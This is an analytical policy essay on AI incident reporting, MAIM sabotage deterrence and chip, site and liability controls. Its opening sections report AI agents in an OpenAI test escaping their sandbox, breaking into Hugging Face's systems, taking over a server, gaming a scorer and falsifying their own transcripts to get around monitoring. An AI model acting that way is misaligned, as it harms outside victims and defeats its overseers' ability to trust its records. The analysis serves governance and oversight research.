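On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. The link came to light three days later because each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used.

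Luck also played a part in the detection. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the connection. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), the company said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which made the detection sound more direct than the later report shows it was.

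Shorter reporting deadlines would not have made OpenAI go public sooner. It did so on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July under a 72-hour rule, 25 July under a five-day rule and 4 August under a 15-day rule. The harmful delays came earlier, when staff saw the warnings but did not understand them. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company acknowledges that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

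OpenAI chose whom to tell about the incident. It contacted Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software, and said it was notifying other services where its agents had used people's accounts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

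### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's first statement had said they were after test solutions.

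The most important finding for incident reporting is that agents had researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsified passages. An investigator who relied only on those transcripts could have been misled about what some agents did.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, because that was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said that the report noted any removal important to their conclusions. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their report is strong evidence about what the agents under investigation did, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped those agents sooner.

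### The law after the break-in

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The law's clause on deception is more open to dispute. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and ExploitGym measures hacking. METR reported 16 days after the hearing that the agents had falsified their own transcripts, which could arguably count as deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that the falsified passages did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Until a court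 or the state settles the question, other developers can choose the narrower reading of the clause.

State attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The distinction matters because many duties, including SB 53's transparency reports, apply only when a developer makes a model available to others.

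California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case therefore depends on what OpenAI should have prevented, and the warnings of May, June and early July are likely to matter more than the speed of its disclosure.

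In Europe the dispute may depend on whether the AI Act covers internal testing. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that the Commission had asked how the companies contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think an exemption for research applies. If those lawyers are right, the code's five-day deadline would not help with a break-in during a test.

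### What a low count of reports can show

From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. A low count could mean that few incidents happened, that nobody detected or traced them, or that they fell outside the law. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these cases, so the official count could be zero even for a year with several publicly known hacks.

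Voluntary disclosures don't give a reliable count of incidents either. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had none. Meta disclosed one within days of that report. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not made public.

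If officials knew how likely an incident was to produce a report, they could learn something from a year without reports. In the illustration above, the chance is 16%, so the probability that k incidents produce no reports is 0.84ᵏ. That is about 17% for ten incidents and 4% for 18, so a year without reports is fairly good evidence that there were fewer than 18. But a skilled intruder might reduce the chance of detection from 50% to 5%, and so the chance of a report to 1.6%. It would then take about 186 incidents to make a year without reports about as unlikely. Officials can therefore learn least from a low count about the most capable attackers, who are also the most likely to steal weights.

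Changes from year to year are just as ambiguous. If the number of incidents falls from 100 to 75 while detection improves from 50% to 100%, the number of reports rises from 16 to 24, and the public might conclude that AI has become more dangerous. To interpret the trend, the authority would need to measure detection separately, for example by staging harmless incidents and recording how many the developers notice.

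### Reports from victims

Hugging Face's chief executive called in August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Victims often have more reason than AI companies to report incidents. SB 53 lets any member of the public file a report, but the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, which a victim may be unable to answer until someone has identified the model.

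An authority could solve this by passing technical traces of the attack, such as account names and server addresses, to the large developers and requiring them to search their own logs. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. If it had shared the traces that day and every developer had searched promptly, OpenAI might have found the match three or four days earlier. The search would miss a model running outside a developer's control, but it would take little effort because there are few large developers.

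### Reporting suspicions without flooding the authority

A duty to report suspicions would apply earlier. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server, six days before they broke into Hugging Face. A report then might not have prevented the attack, since officials would have needed to see a danger that OpenAI's staff had missed. But they could have asked why the company was about to resume its evaluations.

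The Next Web reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal focuses on conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the takeover of OpenAI's own server, which was the clearest warning.

The usual objection is that the authority would receive more false alarms than it could handle. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Reporting every automated alert would be unworkable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. If monitoring software flagged 1% of 50,000 agents, a single round of testing would produce 500 reports.

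The number of reports becomes manageable if developers combine alerts with the same cause and report only those their staff cannot quickly explain. Suppose 15 developers each send 20 such reports a month, and an official spends four hours on each report. The work would take 1,200 hours a month, enough to occupy about eight full-time staff. If 1% of the reports were serious, the office would find three serious incidents a month. Whether that is worth eight salaries depends on how often an early warning leads anyone to act.

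OpenAI says that under its new internal rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A law could use the same trigger, requiring developers to send a notice whenever they pause a test or take a system offline for this reason, and a fuller report later. It would have required a notice on 5 July but not on 27 June, when staff understood where the alert came from and let the test continue. Such a law could make companies reluctant to pause, so the notice would have to be brief and carry no penalty.

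### Logs that the suspect cannot rewrite

Investigators need records that neither an intruder nor an embarrassed company can change. A developer could send its logs, or hashes of them, to an independent custodian as it creates them. As with copies of a cloud company's logs, this would expose later edits but not entries that were false from the start.

At OpenAI, parts of some transcripts were false from the start, because the agents had found a way to run one command while a different one appeared in the record. To catch this, the custodian would have to compare the transcripts with records from equipment the agents could not reach, such as a separate device that logs network traffic. The logs would also contain secrets, which would make the custodian a target, as regulators are.

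Good records are most useful to investigators the developer doesn't choose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. Starting with a narrower investigation fits reporting deadlines of a few days, when a developer may know little more than that something has gone wrong. The investigators' remit should include how the company handled earlier warnings, a subject OpenAI excluded from METR's remit.

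### Protecting companies that come forward

A company that sees OpenAI face a lawsuit, demands from attorneys general and a possible EU investigation after its disclosure may decide to say less about its own incidents. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of their judgements in drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

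A *safe harbour* would protect companies that report incidents from some legal consequences. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and it does not punish misleading statements about risk made reasonably and in good faith. But it gives no immunity for the incident itself. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could escape responsibility for the harm by reporting it, and the victims would be left with the losses.

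A narrower version would bar prosecutors from using a prompt notice as evidence of fault, but they could still challenge the underlying conduct using other evidence, including the logs. A late or false notice would get no protection. Developers would then have a reason to report a suspicion before their lawyers had decided what it meant. The protection would also have to cover thefts of weights that have not yet hurt anyone. These are the easiest incidents for a company to keep quiet, and SB 53 does not currently require it to report them.

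## Deterrence by sabotage, which needs weak security

Unlike the safeguards described so far, deterrence by sabotage works better when computers are easier to break into, because it relies on governments being able to enter one another's AI projects and disable them. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

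### The argument for mutual sabotage

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If only one government had it, that government might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to treat both possibilities as threats to their survival and to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeds. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much reason to make the attempt.

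They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research by themselves and build their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that no rival could close.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only until states can agree on something easier to verify.

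A government would start with the mildest measures and escalate if the project continued:

| Step | Example | Does it need weak computer security? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies find out what a project is training | Yes, unless an insider helps |
| Covert sabotage | Hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run | Yes, unless an insider helps |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or power | Yes, though not necessarily on the AI servers |
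| Physical attack | Missiles hit the data centre | No |
| Wider hostilities | A government threatens targets unrelated to AI | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are not advocating attacks. They believe states will threaten sabotage anyway, and they want to make those threats more predictable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction from the recommendation and assigns probabilities to the prediction. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement.

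### An agreement to stay vulnerable

When MAIM was proposed, its assumption of weak security was correct, at least for American projects. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo described a study circulated in the White House that found China could spy on all the new American data centres. The redacted public version, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), adds that countries besides China have probably penetrated the American laboratories.

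Hendrycks and colleagues want the superpowers' AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, so they ask the superpowers not to harden them against each other. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should oppose "cybersecurity level 5", the standard that the SL5 Task Force is trying to make achievable, while people who prefer the race should harden data centres now.

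An agreement to stay hackable would be much harder to check than the 1972 treaty. Satellites could photograph large radars and missile sites, but a patched server looks the same as an unpatched one. A government could check its rival's compliance only by trying to break in. If the attempt failed, the government would not know whether the rival had cheated or just installed routine updates.

Even routine updates weaken deterrence, because they fix flaws that saboteurs could use. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the number of *zero-days*, software flaws still unknown to the software's makers, as a measure of deterrence. By that measure, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners use AI to find and repair such flaws, weakens deterrence with each repair. Few people would want hospitals and banks to keep running faulty software so that governments could sabotage AI projects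 that use the same programs.

Governments would also rather see weak security in their rivals' projects than in their own. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Both plans would be easier if Chinese laboratories stayed poorly secured, but it would be much harder to persuade Washington to leave American laboratories equally vulnerable.

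### Closed to criminals, open to rival states

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They think companies can protect weights well enough to do this, though they consider security that could stop a superpower implausible. That goal corresponds to roughly SL3 or SL4 in RAND's terms, which should stop criminals but might not stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

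Sabotage is hard to time because an operation in RAND's highest class can take several years, while a recursion might last only months. Saboteurs would have to break in long beforehand and stay hidden, and an ordinary software update might lock them out. A careful government would therefore want several ways in. If it has five, and each independently has a 50% chance of still working a year later, there is about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one works. But if criminals have a 10% chance of discovering each one during that year, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that they find at least one.

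States can also lose the tools they collect. The WannaCry ransomware spread using an attack tool reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. And AI is narrowing the skill gap between criminals and states, so a weakness that only an intelligence service could exploit in 2025 may be within a criminal group's reach a few years later.

Some forms of access would be harder for criminals to share. Before a server is delivered, a state could hide a component in it that accepts only commands signed with a secret key. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that an American project built from existing parts could contain Chinese components of this kind. They might suit MAIM well because they could give access to China alone, but no American government would knowingly install them, since China could also use them to steal model weights or spy on the armed forces.

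A better solution would be to protect the weights closely and leave the building's supporting systems more exposed. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data slows theft but does not protect the cooling pumps. A rival could then shut down the data centre but not copy the model. This would keep the weights from terrorists and preserve part of the threat of sabotage, although terrorists could attack the pumps too. It would also rule out covert sabotage of training and make it harder for the rival to learn whether there was anything worth stopping.

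In the comments on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney's essay criticizing MAIM, a reader who defended MAIM pointed out that stealing a rival's weights narrows the gap between the two countries, much as sabotage does. The essay treats the ease of theft as a reason to doubt that any country would gain a lead large enough to justify sabotage. A government that expects to copy the winning model can wait, provided it has enough chips to use the copy.

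### Where the line is

Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could add a little more computing power and automate a little more research each month without ever taking a step that justified an attack as clearly as a missile launch would. David Abecassis adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a model trained for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a government cannot ban one and allow the other. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable.

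Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work even when lines are vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also clarify their limits by talking. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

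Vague lines work less well when the forbidden activity is hidden inside a company. Abecassis points out that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Current spying may be good enough to start the process, which makes weak security even more important to the scheme. Abecassis also thinks governments may have only days or weeks to act before a recursion finishes, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years.

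### Whether delay is enough

Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good copy. Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11% of the chips in a training run, a 100-day run would take about 112 days. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

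Repeated attacks would cause longer delays. If a saboteur set a project back by a month every quarter, a year's work would take 18 months. That six-month delay might preserve the balance of power, because Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. But it would not prevent superintelligence, which matters if the main danger is that its makers lose control of it.

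Delay also has to outweigh the prize. Suppose success is worth V to a government, the attempt costs K, and sabotage has a probability p of stopping it for good. The attempt is still worthwhile if

(1 − p) × V > K

If a project's success is worth 20 times its cost, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter a government from attempting it. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that the threat of losing the project adds little, since a government that gives up voluntarily loses it too. To deter with a less reliable attack, rivals would have to add a punishment, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis considers adding such a punishment far more dangerous.

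Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone. The threat makes the racing government spend money on protection and may steer it away from the riskiest methods. A government that ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions. These benefits are reasonable, but much smaller than preventing a bid for dominance.

### Hardened and scattered data centres

A government determined to race could bury its data centres or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that burying them would take resources from the race. The reader who defended MAIM suggested that rivals could threaten to attack a large underground site as soon as construction began. Small sites are harder to find, and a developer willing to accept some extra cost can already train across several of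 them.

Better computer security could do harm if physical security did not improve with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. A government that could no longer sabotage a rival's project would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. This is the best argument for leaving AI projects somewhat vulnerable, and there is no similar argument in the other proposals.

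### Who did it, and what happens next

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that victims could identify their attackers, since advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is already making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state has less reason to start a project it expects to be sabotaged, whoever the saboteur is.

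This reply conflicts with their claim that early attacks can signal that someone has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can slow a project, but the victim cannot tell whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it cannot compete in AI. Russia could attack an American laboratory and let China take the blame.

A wrong guess could have severe consequences. Hacking a data centre's power supply comes close to the attack on infrastructure that American generals have said might bring a nuclear response. The CNAS report says cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes the report's observation that conventional weapons can destroy data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is a real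 danger, but they attribute it to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM, and argue that agreed steps would make escalation less likely.

Two of Rehman's co-authors at RAND have since proposed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If attackers can usually break in, this resilience would have to come more from spare data centres and offline copies than from keeping intruders out.

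### When the evidence is also open to attack

MAIM works best when attackers can read secrets but do nothing else. If the United States and China could each see what the other was training, neither would have to assume the worst. Each could notice early if the other started a recursion, and a government that was behaving well could benefit from being watched.

But sabotage requires changing things as well as reading them. An intruder who can spoil a training run can probably also alter the records that describe it, and the owner can plant false records for spies to find. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is really attempting a recursion. Intelligence analysts would recognise 90% of real attempts, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time when there was none. If they raise the alarm, the chance that it is real is

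(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

If forged records raised the rate of false reports to 20%, that chance would fall to about 8%. A third country that wanted a conflict could provoke one by planting convincing evidence in a single laboratory. The accused government would struggle to clear itself by opening its records, because everyone would know they were easy to change.

Sabotage can also cause unintended harm. A hidden change meant to make a model useless might make it behave dangerously instead. Delaney suggests that China could deter the military use of American AI just by claiming to have planted such changes, whether or not it had. The claim would work only because the developers could not prove it false.

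If neither side notices intrusions, sabotage can't serve as a warning. Hardware failed several times a day while Meta was training Llama 3.1, so a saboteur who added one more failure to a run like that would be hard to spot. The developers would lose time without realising that a rival was warning them. A nervous government could make the opposite mistake and blame ordinary failures on an enemy.

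Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these from outside, so they would not have to trust records taken from a hacked computer. But governments would have to act well before anyone could build superintelligence, and would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI in the meantime.

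## Controls that rest on factories, buildings, people and law

Controls on physical things and on people should keep most of their force even if attackers can usually break into computers. Nobody can copy a chip factory over a network, and a data centre's building is still there even if an intruder controls every computer inside it. But most of these controls use a computer somewhere, for instance to store a list of chips or receive an anonymous tip.

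### Chip factories and their machines

AI chip production depends on very few companies, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Inspectors could watch all of these companies' plants, and as a last resort governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for leading AI chips infeasible today because the plants are so large and complex.

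Governments already restrict exports of EUV machines. Ansari judges that factory construction can be monitored now, but that full control of production would need more engineering work. The MATCH Act, proposed in the US Congress, would extend export restrictions to some deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the bill also covers support for machines already in China and gives allies 150 days to align their rules. If a machine needs maintenance, its seller keeps some control over it after delivery, even without a digital lock.

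The bill has angered the allies whose help it needs. Up to $9 billion in sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise". ASML's finance chief said the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. But the warning deserves attention, because factory controls work only while there are few suppliers.

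These controls rely on computers in two ways. First, a factory's systems record how many chips it makes, and someone could alter the records, but inspectors can check them against physical supplies. If each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 8 million stacks, the packagers can't have finished more than a million chips. Second, thieves could steal the designs of chipmaking machines. But designs alone don't give a country the skill to build and run the machines, and new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026).

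The main gap in controls on new chip production is that they don't cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide.

### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can find and count many of the existing chips in person. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of Scher and Thiergart's report, says inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology. They would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips left.

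Inspectors counting chips have to make sure a company doesn't show them the same chips twice. A company could declare 10,000 chips at each of two sites, secretly move half of the total elsewhere, and truck the remaining 10,000 from one site to the other if inspectors visit a week apart. Numbered seals on the racks or same-day visits to both sites would expose this. Inspectors could also check a new data centre for hidden rooms during construction, a method that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows from nuclear inspection.

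Staff numbers limit what inspectors can do. Rahman cites the precedent of United States and Russian inspections of nuclear sites, with 18 short-notice visits a year. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would reach each one about once every 19 to 74 years. An AI treaty would need many more visits, or inspectors based at the largest sites.

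Cameras and chip inventories are the digital weak points, because an intruder could replace a camera's live video with old footage or edit the list. Inspectors can keep a paper copy of the list and check the seals by hand. During a visit, they can also hold a newly chosen number in front of each camera and confirm that it appears in the recording. This doesn't prove that the camera worked the week before, so inspectors still need the seals.

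Even a correct count covers only the sites that inspectors know about.

### What satellites and electricity meters can find

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller, measuring size in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column assumes that each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed.

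| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to train with 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 7.9 years |

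A program cited by Koopmanschap and Barten recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 5,000 chips might therefore go unnoticed, yet could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Someone hiding a data centre can avoid the public grid by putting it inside a power plant, and Wasil and colleagues list this among their evasion methods. The records also produce false leads, because cryptocurrency mines draw steady power around the clock, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 of these mines.

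Even large data centres might escape detection if their builders hide them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that an underwater site with the power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect its construction. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier, because the deliveries and staff look normal.

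Satellite monitoring of data centres is already in use and doesn't need permission from the country being observed. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes it as an independent check on published lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power in secret.

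Analysis of satellite images also depends on software, and *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines attacks on the AI programs that interpret them. Human analysts can recheck important sites, and images from a second satellite company would help expose a forged one, but neither precaution is practical for every building in a large country.

### Training spread over small sites

A developer may not need a large site. Chips in a normal training run constantly exchange data over very fast links. In the newer method that Rahman models, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the other sites a compressed summary of the changes. A 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, slower than the average American household's download speed, is enough.

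Rahman calculated what this would cost a developer that trained for about two years and kept every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the registration limit in a proposed AI treaty.

| Operations | Rule evaded | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
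| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows the loss from spreading training across sites. At the largest scale, the developer gets a model about as good as one trained at a single site with a fifth of the computing power. These results extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so the evidence is strong for the first row but much weaker for the third.

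Monitoring internet traffic would not help much, because the developer can disguise the volume and route of the data. Rahman recommends tracking chips instead, since a run spread across many sites needs more of them in total. Regulators should also register sites by the amount of memory in their chips as well as by speed, because some older chips are only modestly fast but have a lot of memory, which suits this kind of training. A memory limit would force the developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about half. With more sites, more staff would also know about the project.

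### Staff who talk

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, two of the layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, need little new technology, so governments could use them at short notice. They can also expose cheating that defeats the technical checks, such as replacing a chip or falsifying a log, because somebody has to do the cheating and could reveal it.

Public credits give an idea of how many people could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it is 18%. If threats against staff cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report from the group of 287 falls to 25%.

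Payment can encourage people to report violations. An American programme for financial fraud gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after reporting the bank Merrill Lynch. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports has passed the US Senate, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports.

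That bill also provides for anonymous reports through an online portal, which is a serious weakness if attackers can break into most computers. A government that reads the portal's data can identify the whistleblower, and staff who expect this will stay silent. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees. If inspectors interview everyone, a meeting does not identify anyone as an informer. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would protect the employer's other secrets.

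Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, which can watch their staff and threaten their families. Interviews are limited too, because loyal employees may lie well. A project that uses AI to automate more of its research also needs fewer people, which leaves fewer who could report it or be interviewed. Someone still has to build and maintain the data centres, but those workers may not know what the chips are computing.

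### Liability, insurance and penalties

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and courts can already impose it. Barnett notes that rules based mainly on liability may not need comprehensive monitoring of training runs. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in will test how well existing law deals with harm caused by AI agents.

Liability can prevent harm only if the company expects to pay enough. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of damage, the company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, and victims would have a 30% chance of proving their case. The company would then expect to pay $6 billion (30% of $20 billion), far too little to make it as careful as the danger requires. Fixed penalties can be even smaller, such as the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

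Compulsory insurance could raise the money available to victims. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect a developer's security and charge careless developers more. But insurance works best when losses are independent. One flaw in software that every developer uses could lead to claims from all of them at once, so insurers might cap their payments or refuse to cover the worst cases.

Even liability law depends on computer security. Victims have to show which model harmed them, and the best proof is often in the developer's logs, which an intruder or the developer could alter. Strict liability removes part of the problem because victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to trace the harm to a particular model.

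Courts usually cannot reach a thief in another country, but the law could make developers liable for what thieves do with stolen models. This would give developers a reason to protect the weights, and a reason not to train a model they could not protect well enough.

### Limits on what developers train

If thieves can take any model worth stealing, deciding to train a dangerous model is in effect deciding to spread it. Even a moderate risk of theft adds up over time. A model with a 20% chance of being stolen each year has only about a 33% chance of staying secret for five years.

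Barnett argues that governments should be ready to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large groups of chips before a model is trained, but afterwards they would also have to watch every small group that could run a copy.

Deleting the model would not solve this problem, because nobody has a reliable way to prove to another government that no copy remains. Barnett considers a failure of chip monitoring reversible, because governments can repair or replace the equipment, but considers the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

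In the plan Barnett describes, governments would ban training above a set number of operations, gather chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. The plan would let people keep using existing models, so it assumes that none of them is too dangerous. If one is, the plan can still prevent its successors but can't remove stolen copies.

The strongest objection is that limits on training become harder to enforce every year. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Inspectors would then have to find sites a tenth the size, which satellites may not be able to distinguish from hospitals. To slow the improvement in algorithms, Barnett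 would also restrict research and might have officials regularly interview researchers about their work. Many people would find these measures harder to accept than a limit on chips.

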